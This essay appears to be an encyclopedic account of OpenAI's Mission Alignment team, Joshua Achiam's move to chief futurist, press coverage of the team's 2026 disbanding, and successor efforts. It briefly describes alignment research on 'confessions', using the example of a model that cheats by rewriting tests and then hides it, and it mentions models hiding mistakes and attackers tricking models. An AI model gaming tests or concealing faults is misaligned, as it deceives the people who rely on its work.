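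They argued from history that general-purpose technologies have often done more than particular weapons to change which countries are powerful. The marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude, was made for commercial shipping, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Pruet and colleagues thought general AI systems could have similar effects, because these systems can speed up science, planning and the gathering of information all at once.

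Next they argued that AI would probably keep improving. They concluded that deep learning will solve any problem where success can be measured, given enough computing power and data. This claim is nearly impossible to refute, because any failure can be blamed on too little computing power. But their argument only requires the weaker claim that fast progress might continue, and they had decent evidence for that. The largest models of the time had used more than ten billion times as much computing as the largest models of 2010, and performance had risen steadily with it.

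They then described three ways in which AI could upset relations between countries, and picked one unanswered technical question for each.

**Deterrence.** If AI sped up military science so much that research on detecting submarines went ten times as fast from 2030, the ten years to 2040 would bring a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and deter an attack only as long as enemies can't find them. At that faster pace, detection technology would overtake anything their designers had planned for by the time the last submarine was first deployed.

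The factor of ten is an illustration, and the paper acknowledged how little anyone knew. It quoted Microsoft's chief executive, who wanted to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, and two researchers who warned that AI might slow science down by making wrong theories more useful. An interview for the paper with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, provided a good objection to the submarine example. He said that AI's military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it: "if your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat", however good the feast. Even after a century of discoveries in a decade, a navy would still need to build the sensors and place them in the ocean.

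The paper considers whether more computing power for AI would make a country decisively stronger. In its scenario, one of two countries is permanently behind in AI and can either attack the leader's AI programme or wait. It has a reason to attack only if it would lose more by being weaker than by fighting a war. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, being behind is tolerable and waiting is better. An early attack may seem less bad than waiting if AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage. Neither country knows in advance how quickly AI will improve, so a government that expects the worst may attack out of fear even when progress would in fact have been slow.

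Small differences in computing power might also have sudden effects. Some plans contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until several steps later. If a trap becomes apparent only at the seventh step, a planner who can look five steps ahead will walk into it, while one who can look eight steps ahead can avoid it and set the same trap for others. In that case, an improvement from six steps to eight would matter far more than one from three to five. Achiam made a similar point at the February Forum event, saying that a chess program thinking ten moves ahead would probably always beat one thinking five ahead. But chess players see the whole board and know the rules, and governments usually have to guess about both. The paper's definition of planning depth allows for unreliable information, but the paper doesn't measure how far ahead any government or AI system could plan in practice.

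They proposed two measures. "National Inference Compute" would be the rate at which a country could produce AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would be the time between a government's decision to direct computing power to a national purpose and the machines being ready. A country with many chips spread across private companies might score well on the first and badly on the second.

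**Secrets.** Pruet and colleagues asked whether AI would make secrets last for less time. They separated facts about people, such as what a cabinet said about going to war, from facts about nature, such as an algorithm or a trick of physics. AI might guess the first kind from patterns in behaviour. It might rediscover the second kind without spying, because anybody clever enough can find them. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, years before academics published it. AI could also help a country create new secrets that its rivals would have trouble noticing, because a system in a small data centre might make a discovery like that in weeks.

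Advance warning matters most here. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for breaking common forms of encryption with a quantum computer. The US standards agency announced a competition to find replacements about two decades later, but AI might leave much less time to respond.

The paper argues that uncertainty is dangerous. Governments that hear both that AI will transform war and that it can't add four-digit numbers are likely to do nothing, and this may have created "a period of false stability". The paper says AI companies should help by answering the technical questions. That conclusion suits AI companies because it makes them indispensable to governments, but several of the outside experts also asked for closer work with technology firms. The paper contains no experiments or forecasts, and is best read as a list of questions for further study.

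### Whose paper was it?

OpenAI's newsletter said Achiam had co-authored the paper "in his new role", and in the same issue Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, called it "Josh's paper". Achiam says he became chief futurist in February 2026, so he had been in the job for less than a week on the date printed on the paper. The paper involved interviews with 18 senior people and comments from ten readers, so work on it must have begun before he took the job. Some passages also read as if they were written in 2025, such as a sentence about what the US defence department "will spend" on research that year.

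Most of the work must therefore have been done while Achiam was head of mission alignment. Someone who relied on the newsletter would credit the work to the chief futurist's office and might conclude that the mission alignment team had published nothing.

The paper was not necessarily a team project. The title page gives every author's affiliation as OpenAI, and it is unknown whether Makanju or Reiber had any connection with the team. Jason Pruet probably did. His profile on Product Hunt, a website for new technology products, is titled *Jason Pruet* and describes him as a physicist who held leadership positions at two US nuclear weapons laboratories and joined the Mission Alignment team in 2025. The profile is a weak source, but it fits the other evidence, since he followed Achiam into the chief futurist's office.

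Pruet is the paper's first author and Achiam its last. In many sciences this would mean that Pruet did most of the work and Achiam supervised it, but customs differ and the paper doesn't list each author's contribution. Three of the interviewees were leaders at Los Alamos, where Pruet once worked, which also suggests that he had a large part in the paper. The paper is likely linked to the team, because Pruet was probably a member and Achiam said that international security was one of his main topics.

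### The other members

Platformer reported that the team had seven employees, but apart from Achiam and Pruet, only one other possible member has been named. *Bianca Martin*, an entry in the business directory The Org, gives Martin's position at OpenAI as "Mission Alignment" and describes a background in policy research, programme management and operations, with a master's degree in practical ethics. It also credits Martin with helping to launch GPT-3 at Vicarious AI, but GPT-3 was OpenAI's model. Given that error, the entry alone doesn't establish that Martin was on the team.

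If both entries are right, the team included a physicist from the national security world and someone with experience in policy and running programmes. Those backgrounds would suit the work on security and philanthropy better than research on training models. Pruet's profile lists him as a "member of the technical staff", which is a common title at AI companies and doesn't show that he did technical alignment. Two people are too few to characterise the whole team.

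No public account describes an internal programme that the team ran, such as training for new staff or a procedure for reviewing products. Kwon mentioned in October 2025 that he and Achiam had done "a couple of things internally" together, but he may have meant only talks to employees.

### Achiam's criticism of OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. OpenAI had issued it as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. But OpenAI also asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California law Encode had worked on that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

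Calvin made this public on 10 October, after the governor signed the law, and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that Achiam replied the same day with his own thread, written in a personal capacity. He began by saying he was taking "possibly a risk to my whole career", then said "this doesn't seem great". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reported the remark.

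Achiam agreed with his employer that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but he objected to how it was fighting him. He wrote that OpenAI could fight Musk with what was already public, and that there were many productive ways to take part in the debate over SB 53. He said the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", because it had a duty to all of humanity. Kwon defended the subpoenas the same day, writing that they were a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit, and that Encode's support for Musk and its incompletely disclosed funding raised legitimate questions. Goldman reported that Encode denied receiving money from Musk.

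Achiam spoke for himself, and nothing connects the thread to his team, although the name "mission alignment" would lead one to expect its head to compare the company's conduct with its stated purpose. His remark about his career suggests that he did not think his job entitled him to criticise OpenAI in public. It is unclear whether he knew about the subpoenas beforehand or argued against them inside the company, but if he did, he did not prevent them.

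Achiam kept his post. About three weeks later, he and Kwon appeared together at the Forum to explain the restructuring, and neither mentioned the subpoenas. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had also received a subpoena, and had complained that OpenAI in effect wanted a list of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring.

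## How the press described the team in February 2026

Most people who know of the Mission Alignment team probably learned about it from reports that OpenAI had closed it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, broke the story in February 2026, and other outlets had picked it up by the 12th. They agreed that the team was gone and that Achiam had a new title, but they disagreed about whether the team had kept OpenAI's models safe or mostly explained the company's mission to people. Closing it was alarming if it had kept the models safe, and a much smaller event otherwise.

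### What each outlet wrote

Platformer wrote that OpenAI had created the team "to promote the company's stated mission". OpenAI described the team similarly, according to Data Phoenix, an AI news site, which quoted the company as calling it a "support function" meant to explain OpenAI's mission and "the impact of AI" to employees and the public. Support functions are departments, such as legal or human resources, that help a company run but don't make what it sells, and the job OpenAI described would not have required training a model.

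Data Phoenix wrote that this might sound superficial, but that the team also had to make sure OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with its mission. Explaining the mission to new engineers mainly requires knowing it well, while checking a pricing decision against it requires seeing the decision before it is final and having managers who are willing to listen. Data Phoenix gave no source for this second duty. It fits Altman's 2024 note, which asked Achiam to get "all pieces (and culture) right", better than OpenAI's statement does, but it could simply be an interpretation of that note.

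Other outlets described the team's work as safety work. In *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, an article for the Indian magazine Business Today, Panda (2026) wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to ensure that its models "remained safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", and called the team a "core safety-focused unit". Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, described the closure as one of a series of changes to OpenAI's "safety functions". The phrase "AGI mission safety" does not appear in Altman's note or OpenAI's statement. Its meaning is unclear, but it seems to merge the two senses of alignment.

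Platformer and OpenAI agree on the team's purpose, but their accounts may not be independent. Platformer had the story first and could have taken its description from the company. Its author discloses at the top of the column that "my boyfriend works at Anthropic", one of OpenAI's main competitors. A writer who wanted to make OpenAI look bad could easily have called this a safety team, and Platformer's opening account didn't, which counts in favour of its description.

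Panda's article is weaker evidence. Panda credited Platformer with the figure of "six or seven" employees, but Platformer had reported seven, so Panda may have relied partly on someone else's summary. Panda also described this as the second such team OpenAI had closed, after Superalignment, and left out AGI Readiness. Data Phoenix made the same omission.

### Where the technical description came from

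Panda's description closely resembles OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment*, which describes the company's Alignment team as dedicated to making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Panda used the same three terms in the same order and left out only "consistently". Each term is common in writing about AI, so a journalist could have arrived at any of them alone, but it seems less likely that all three ended up in that order by chance.

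The advertisement is for a technical research job on a different team. OpenAI wanted people who could build large machine-learning systems and run experiments on them. One listed task is to train models to be "calibrated on correctness and risk". A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Another task is to find out how alignment changes with computing power, data, the length of a task and the resources of an attacker. A researcher might measure how often attackers can trick a model into helping with something dangerous, then repeat the test with a larger model and with attackers who make ten times as many attempts. The advertisement also refers to making models "robustly follow human intent", including in "adversarial or high-stakes" situations, which is a standard description of technical alignment.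 It does not mention Achiam, Mission Alignment, or the work on philanthropy and international security that he described.

The job board MisuJob has a copy of OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* (2024) marked as posted on 27 August 2024, 29 days before Altman announced Achiam's new job. Unless that date is wrong, OpenAI can't have written the description for Mission Alignment. Job boards don't always keep accurate records, but the copy looks like an older version because it places the job only in San Francisco, while the later one on OpenAI's own site also allows London.

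The later version of the advertisement was still on OpenAI's site in November 2026. Somebody had added a paragraph about candidates who can turn a vague question about a model's behaviour into an experiment, but had left the description of the team unchanged. This suggests that the Alignment team had the same job before, during and after Mission Alignment's existence, though it isn't proof, because companies often leave old text in their advertisements for years.

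Panda gave no source for the sentence. The confusion could have started when a reporter with an hour to write up another outlet's exclusive searched for OpenAI's alignment team to find out what the closed team did, found the "About the Team" section of the advertisement, and didn't notice that "Mission" was missing from the name. Panda could have made this mistake or repeated it from someone who had. Someone at OpenAI could also have supplied the description. That would make it real evidence about Mission Alignment, but it would then conflict with the company's official statement.

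So OpenAI almost certainly first used these words to describe the Alignment team. The best explanation for their use about Mission Alignment is that someone confused the two teams, but nobody has confirmed this, and it is unknown who first applied the words to Mission Alignment.

### The Alignment team before and after February 2026

The Alignment and Mission Alignment teams existed at the same time. *Announcing* is by an OpenAI researcher who had joined "the Alignment team" in January 2025, about four months after Achiam's appointment. In December 2025, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog mentioned "dedicated research teams for alignment and safety" and invited applications to two of them, Alignment and Safety Systems. It didn't mention Mission Alignment. That omission from a hiring notice means little, because a team of seven may have had no vacancies. But the blog was open to people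 across the company, so if Achiam's team had been running experiments on models, it would have been an obvious place to publish them.

The blog's opening post presented research on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as something OpenAI intended to do safely. In the comments under *Announcing*, a reader was sad to see this treated as settled. The reader had hoped that the safety team would try to determine whether it could be done safely at all, and would argue against it if not. An OpenAI safety researcher replied that experiments could probably show whether the company's path looked safe so far, and that gathering this evidence was what its safety researchers were best placed to do. The researcher added that if the attempted fixes kept failing, the safety researchers could present the results as a case against continuing.

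That is a reasonable division of labour, but somebody still has to decide how much failure justifies stopping. This would have been a natural question for a team responsible for the mission, but neither the researcher nor anyone else in the discussion mentioned that OpenAI had such a team.

The Alignment team continued after February 2026, and OpenAI kept advertising jobs on it, including one described in *Researcher, Alignment Science*. The Alignment Science team trains models to do what users are actually asking for and to be honest about the result. Its recent work includes "confessions", in which a model gives its answer and then reports what was wrong with it. For example, if a programmer asks a model to fix some code until it passes a set of tests, and the model cheats by rewriting the tests, researchers would train it to admit this afterwards so that the programmer knows not to trust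 the code.

OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* also continued, and by November 2026 its front page listed LASER, a method that combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth using in safety tests. In July, five months after Achiam's team had closed, Gizmodo referred to Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as head of alignment. In August Axios cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. That was not a good sign, but the teams existed. OpenAI had not closed the team that worked on keeping its models safe, although Panda's description, taken literally, implied that it had.

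The teams' work overlapped more than their names suggest. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Program Manager, Alignment* lists organising events and fellowships, working with the policy, legal and communications departments, and taking on safety priorities that "don't otherwise have an owner". Much of this could also describe a job on Mission Alignment. The blog also published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, which is close to one of Achiam's subjects. So the fact that someone on a team organised meetings or wrote about governments doesn't show that the team did no technical work. The difference is that the Alignment team has also published experiments.

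### The case for the technical reading

The existence of an Alignment team doesn't rule out that Mission Alignment also did technical work, because a company can have more than one group working on the same problem, as OpenAI clearly does. It describes the Alignment Science team's work as done "alongside broader value alignment efforts", and a journalist could reasonably have assumed that a team called Mission Alignment was part of those efforts.

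Achiam's career also suggests that the team did more than explain the mission. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai about his departure that July, describes him as a student of the AI researcher Pieter Abbeel. He had also spent years on safety research at OpenAI. He would be a little odd as a choice if the job was only to explain the mission, since a good writer or teacher could do that. He also said he had studied new kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks don't cover, which is safety work. At least four of the team's seven employees have never been named in public, and some of them could have been training models.

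These points support describing the team as partly concerned with safety, but they give much weaker support to Panda's more specific claim about the company's models. Achiam had chosen to move away from technical research, and he could have studied new kinds of risk without training a model. The unnamed employees can't count as evidence for either side until their work is known.

A paper reporting experiments by a member of the team would be enough to change this assessment, as would a colleague's statement crediting the team with changing how a model behaved. Neither has appeared. The closest evidence is Natalie Cone's ambiguous remark at the October 2025 Forum event, which might have meant that Achiam's team led some of OpenAI's work with outsiders on evaluating models.

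吕 made a much stronger claim, that Achiam lost the power to review new products before their release when he became chief futurist. If he had held that power as head of Mission Alignment, he could have examined every launch, and OpenAI's phrase "support function" would be badly misleading. But 吕 gave no source for the claim. Altman didn't mention such a power when he created the post, nor did Achiam when he described his work. The claim also fits poorly with the rest of the article, which describes the team's purpose as keeping technology development in line with OpenAI's mission. Even if the claim is true, reviewing products is a different job from making models follow human intent.

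### Was it Superalignment's successor?

By the summer of 2026, some outlets were describing Mission Alignment as one of a series of closed safety teams. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, published in July by the technology site The Next Web, called it "Superalignment's successor". Gizmodo wrote more cautiously that month that it "seems to have been the successor".

A successor normally takes over the earlier team's people, resources or problem. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, as TNW noted, but Altman promised Achiam none. The only projects a departing employee is known to have handed to Achiam came from AGI Readiness, a policy group. Mission Alignment probably seemed like Superalignment's successor because OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and announced Achiam's job, with "alignment" in the title, four months later.

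The Alignment team has a better claim to be Superalignment's successor. Superalignment's subject is difficult because people may not be able to tell whether an AI far more capable than they are has done what they asked. If it writes a million lines of code overnight, no engineer can read them all by morning. In the August 2024 advertisement, three months after Superalignment closed, OpenAI sought researchers to work on alignment techniques that would improve as models became more capable, and on "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervision that still work when a model's output is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided. This work is very close to Superalignment's, and although the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI formally transferred the work, nothing comparable connects Superalignment with Achiam's team.

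TNW's coverage was inconsistent. In August, its *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) listed three safety structures that OpenAI had taken apart: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, and Preparedness, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The list did not include Mission Alignment. TNW didn't explain the change, which may have been an oversight, but it suggests that even a publication critical of these closures had no settled view of what the team had been.

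CTech, an Israeli technology news site, gave a different account that August, describing AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as "predecessors" of Preparedness. This can't be right for Mission Alignment, because OpenAI set up Preparedness in 2023, a year before Achiam's appointment. The article also calls Denise Dresser OpenAI's chief financial officer, while Axios and TNW both call her chief revenue officer, so the article isn't a reliable guide to the company's organisation.

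These later articles added no new information about what the team did and are better evidence of how its reputation changed. In February, Platformer described the team as promoting the mission. Five months later, press coverage said without qualification that it had taken over from OpenAI's best-known safety team.

### OpenAI's reasons to play the team down

OpenAI had good reasons to describe the team to reporters as a minor support function rather than as the team responsible for keeping the company to its mission. It had already closed two teams that journalists associated with safety, and a third closure would have been an easy story for them. Altman and the company were defendants in several lawsuits related to safety, as Gioino noted later that month, and Musk's lawsuit went before a jury that spring.

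OpenAI also cares how people describe its closures. In August 2026, after the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded Preparedness, a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." But the company's account of the new arrangement, with separate leaders for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, largely matched the newspaper's report, and the two sides mostly disagreed about whether to call it disbanding. In February, OpenAI had not disputed that Mission Alignment was closing. It called the change part of routine reorganisation and described the team in modest terms.

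Although there was a motive to understate, an earlier document supports the statement. In October 2025, about four months before the closure, OpenAI's biography of Achiam already described his job as "defining and evangelizing the mission". Explaining the mission to employees and the public is a fair paraphrase of "evangelizing".

OpenAI's February statement omits the word "defining" and any reference to Altman's request to get all the pieces right. The phrase "the impact of AI" could perhaps cover Achiam's work on international security, but few people would call interviewing retired generals about nuclear deterrence a support function. The statement therefore seems accurate about part of the team's job but too narrow to describe all of it. Panda's description is too broad, and it makes the team sound more important by including work that OpenAI had publicly assigned to somebody else.

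## The disbanding and where the work went

On 11 February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Mission Alignment team "in recent weeks", so the company probably closed it in January or early February, about sixteen months after Altman announced Achiam's job.

Achiam introduced himself as chief futurist in an OpenAI newsletter the same day. He gave his previous post as Head of Mission Alignment but didn't mention that the team had been disbanded, so a subscriber who missed Platformer's story would have learned only that he had changed jobs.

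### The staff and OpenAI's explanation

Platformer wrote that OpenAI had transferred the team's "seven employees" to other teams and mentioned Achiam's new title separately, so it is unclear whether he was one of the seven. Data Phoenix described a "six-to-seven-person team" without explaining the range, which may depend on whether the leader was counted. If Pruet was a member, as seems likely, OpenAI has not identified the new jobs of five or six others.

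OpenAI called the change routine for a fast-moving company. According to Data Phoenix, a spokesperson said the members had moved to different roles where they would do similar work, but did not name the roles. In dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, the spokesperson said the work was now part of what the whole company does.

Reorganisations probably are routine at OpenAI, but that doesn't explain why it broke up this team. The promise of "similar work" is also hard to assess without knowing what the work was. If the team was a support function that explained the mission, OpenAI could easily have divided its duties among other staff, since the company already had a newsletter, a discussion forum and a global affairs department. Questioning the company's decisions is harder to divide up, because someone who reports to Altman and has no product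 to sell can do it more freely than, for example, an employee who sets subscription prices. That employee can ask whether a price serves all of humanity, but their manager will probably care more about revenue.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* also reported OpenAI's confirmation that the members had new roles. Panda's technical description may have come from this article, which presented "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" as OpenAI's own account of the disbanded team. The words are OpenAI's, but they match the older job advertisement for the Alignment team. The article's next sentence, about models that "consistently follow human intent", matches the first post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. Two borrowings from texts about technical alignment make it more likely that a reporter confused the teams and less likely that a spokesperson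 supplied the description.

### The chief futurist's office

In his introduction, Achiam wrote that he would support the mission "by studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". Two weeks later, at the Forum, he called the role "novel and experimental", according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He wanted to think through AI's effects on social life, the economy, science and security, and to be honest with the public about what could go wrong as well as right. Specialists would help him turn this into a realistic picture of a good future. OpenAI's *Virtual Event*, the notice for the talk, described a similar purpose, to help "policymakers and the broader public navigate what's ahead".

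The job was mostly aimed at an audience outside OpenAI. In his 2024 note, Altman had asked Achiam to work "across the company", a request the introduction does not repeat. Achiam included writing for colleagues and joining internal discussions in his description of a good week, but he listed them after reading and talking with experts.

The office seems to have consisted of Achiam and Pruet, and Achiam named no other colleagues in it. He wrote of Pruet as a partner, saying that "Jason and I" would look for dangers early and for benefits worth speeding up. Pruet had also been a civil servant in the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. Data Phoenix could not tell whether Achiam would lead a new team.

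They started with two themes. One was how AI might interact unexpectedly with world events or with progress in other sciences. Achiam compared this with the World Wide Web, which brought online shopping but also let people download designs for 3D-printed guns. Web technology also helped private companies obtain satellite intelligence that once only armed forces had. Few people looking at the early web would have listed either among its risks.

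The other theme was "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. More of it lets a model explore and compare more possibilities, which helps with a hard mathematical problem but not with a question about the weather. If two drug companies use the same model, but only one can afford to run it for a week on each candidate drug, that company may find better drugs. Achiam thought this had surprising implications for competition between companies, for how investors spend their money, and for the contests between nations discussed in the international security paper.

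Achiam hoped that he and Pruet would publish an essay about every two weeks, each exploring one idea and its possible long-term consequences. At that rate they would have published about eleven between the February talk and the end of July, when he left. No such series seems to have appeared, though single essays may have come out elsewhere. The international security paper was released with the announcement of his new post, but most of the work on it dates from his previous one.

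Achiam and Pruet did speak and write in public. In April, Achiam joined Altman and the researcher Adrien Ecoffet to discuss a policy "blueprint" on superintelligence that OpenAI had released that morning. According to the transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Achiam argued that governments and new institutions could use AI to find society's weak points and fix them. He hoped defenders could make cyberattacks so expensive that few people would have a reason to try one. He also said OpenAI had a "special responsibility" to help build policies that benefit working people and poorer countries, so that the gains from AI don't go only to the very wealthy.

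*What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum* (Pruet, 2026) describes a meeting held in San Francisco on 17 June. Guests from philanthropy, national security, universities and healthcare discussed how to make use of the most advanced AI. Philanthropy and national security had been two of Achiam's main topics as head of mission alignment, so the meeting looks like a continuation of that work.

### What continued and what did not

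The table compares the work that Altman, Achiam or OpenAI linked to the old job with what is publicly known about the months after the team closed.

| Work before the closure | February to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| International security | Achiam and Pruet made it a theme of the new office |
| Helping philanthropies use AI | Pruet wrote up the June meeting |
| Risks beyond existing safety frameworks | Achiam spoke about threats to the food supply |
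| Explaining the mission and AI to the public | Achiam gave talks and testified in court |
| Explaining the mission to employees | No named successor |
| Joining discussions of OpenAI's decisions | Achiam described this as part of his new job |
| Culture across the company | No named successor |

Achiam's work on international security had not changed much. At the February event he compared the strategic problems AI creates with those of the 1950s and 1960s, when governments had to learn to step back from a nuclear crisis. He wanted research on similar "off ramps" for a contest over computing power, in which one country's lead might frighten another. He had made a similar argument in the paper he co-wrote.

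Most of the work that visibly continued concerned the world outside OpenAI. Achiam and Pruet chose the themes for the new office, so the continuity is better evidence of what the two of them cared about than of what Altman had asked Achiam to do in 2024. It does not establish that Mission Alignment had always been an outward-looking team, or that OpenAI's modest description of it was right, because the other members might have spent their time on culture and taken that work to their new teams.

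The lack of successors is also hard to interpret, because no public account describes an internal programme on culture even while the team existed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI ended such work, moved it or never really started it. The closure shows that by early 2026 OpenAI no longer wanted a separate team with this name and purpose, but not whether it thought the team had failed, had finished its task or had never been important.

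The closure provides somewhat more evidence about whether the team had formal powers. If every new product had needed the team's approval, OpenAI would have had to give that authority to someone else or drop the step, and either change would have affected everyone preparing a launch. 吕 wrote that OpenAI had moved safety staff into its business lines, and also claimed, without giving a source, that Achiam had lost this kind of authority. OpenAI did not mention transferring such authority in its statements about the closure, as the press reported them.

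### Achiam in court

Achiam described his new job under oath on 13 May 2026, the last day of testimony in the first phase of Musk's lawsuit. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) listed him among several witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit.

Reporters described the chief futurist's job differently. According to The Verge's live notes, which techyes reposted, he said he tried to think about AI's side effects, including those for society, the economy, and national and international security. He called the role "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI". Local News Matters, a Californian news site, reported that he worked on deploying advanced AI safely in the future and on keeping the world safe from it.

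The Verge's version is closer to what Achiam had said in February. The other report might lead a reader to think that he helped decide when models were ready for release. Both could be fair summaries of a longer answer, since studying how AI might destabilise the world is in a sense a way to keep the world safe from it. But reporters who covered the same testimony described his job after Mission Alignment very differently, so two outlets could easily describe the team itself in incompatible ways.

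He called the new post his best attempt to fulfil the mission, presenting the study of AI's effects as a way of pursuing the same goal he had pursued as head of mission alignment. But he was testifying for a company accused of betraying that mission, so he had an obvious reason to describe his job that way.

### Achiam's departure

On 7 July, California time, Achiam announced that he would leave OpenAI at the end of the month. He had worked there for almost nine years, the last five months or so as chief futurist. According to 吕's summary of the announcement, he had no specific reason for leaving and had been considering it for a long time. He wrote that the whole world now knew the "secret" of AI's potential, so it seemed possible to pursue the mission outside a leading laboratory. He ended with a tribute to AGI safety.

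This resembles Brundage's explanation in 2024 that he could do more from outside, and is quite unlike Leike's public criticism of OpenAI's safety culture. 吕 presented the departure as part of an exodus of safety staff from a company preparing to go public, and attributed the wider shift to commercial pressure. Nothing in the summary of Achiam's announcement supports this as his motive, though it may be a reasonable account of what was happening at OpenAI. His explanation doesn't rule out a disagreement either, since people who leave on good terms often keep their complaints to themselves.

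Axios included Achiam in its August report on a wave of executive departures. An anonymous source told Axios that people saw the departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". The source was describing a group that included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, and did not single out Achiam. Axios also seemed to place his exit in the same week as the chief revenue officer's, although Achiam had announced his about a month earlier.

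When 吕 reported the departure, OpenAI had not said whether it would appoint another chief futurist. In his February remarks, Achiam made the post sound heavily dependent on him, including his fondness for collecting textbooks and his habit of asking strangers on Twitter to recommend more. If OpenAI did not replace him, it may have seen the job as an experiment built around one employee rather than a function it needed to keep.

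### Dean Ball and Strategic Futures

Nearly three weeks before Achiam's announcement, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Ball would lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Ball had been a senior adviser on AI policy in the Trump White House and often criticized both the AI industry and the government. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said he expected Ball to "pressure-test and shape our thinking", and that it was good that they would sometimes disagree.

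Ball started on 6 July, the day before Achiam announced that he was leaving. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐晓飞, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, described the two events as OpenAI swapping a safety idealist for a Washington insider. Unnamed analysts similarly considered the chief futurist post a demotion that looked like a promotion. However, OpenAI had recruited Ball before Achiam's departure was public, and Ball wrote that he had been thinking for a few months about joining a leading AI company. Managers might have known of Achiam's plans by then, but nobody at OpenAI has publicly described Ball as his replacement.

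Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the team would work on catastrophic risks, AI systems that improve themselves, the effects of AI on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. Some of this work would lead to public proposals, such as draft legislation. The rest would concern "internal governance" at OpenAI, because Ball believed that AI companies would shape some of the most important decisions about the technology.

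Internal governance overlaps with culture, the part of Achiam's old job that has no other visible successor, but the two are different. Suppose a test shows that a model can help someone break into a power station's computers. Governance determines who must see the result and who can stop the launch. Culture affects whether the engineer who ran the test is afraid to report an ambiguous result, even under good rules, and whether a manager asks for a second opinion that the rules don't require.

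Achiam reported to Altman when he became head of mission alignment, while Ball reports to Kwon. Ball planned to work closely with technical staff, the Preparedness team, lawyers, two policy departments and senior executives. He did not list Achiam's office, which still existed at the time, or mention Mission Alignment. This suggests he wasn't consciously taking over Achiam's work, although he had not yet started and may not have known every part of the company.

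Ball's team has more in common with AGI Readiness. It works on both internal governance and public policy, which covers both of Brundage's kinds of readiness, OpenAI's and the world's. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, the first post on the team's blog, identifies concentration of power as the largest and most serious long-term risk. According to Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, that team was particularly concerned about the same danger. By August, then, OpenAI again had a team covering at least one of AGI Readiness's subjects.

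OpenAI announced the blog, called Intelligence Age, on 20 August, according to OmniAssist, a site that summarises AI news. It is close to what Achiam had hoped to create with Pruet, a place for essays on how AI might change society, but it appeared under another team's name about three weeks after his planned departure. Achiam had used the phrase "Intelligence Age" for a talk in 2025, but the phrase was common at OpenAI, so the name is poor evidence that Ball's team inherited his project.

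In October, Ball gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus" in the AI industry. He said people in the industry accept a future in which machines run companies and governments because they think it's inevitable, even if they don't think it's good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The next month he published a version on OpenAI's blog, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. Achiam had also written about a world in which machines could do everything people care about, but he presented it as a problem for scholars to study, while Ball urged his audience to reject the idea that people must lose control of their institutions.

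## Whether OpenAI lost a safety function

By the summer of 2026, critics counted Mission Alignment among the safety teams that OpenAI had closed, along with Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also ended a fourth team, Preparedness, but OpenAI denied this. The critics argue that a dedicated team gives safety work some protection inside a company with products to sell, and that OpenAI keeps removing that protection.

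### The case for a dedicated team

A separate team can protect resources for safety research. Suppose ten safety researchers work inside the group that is building a new model, and they want two weeks of computing time to check whether it hides its mistakes. The group has a launch date, so its manager asks them to fix a fault in the product first. The request is sensible, and the next one may be too. After a year they might have done very little safety research, although nobody decided to cut it. If they had their own manager and budget, someone would have to take the time away from them openly, and could expect an argument.

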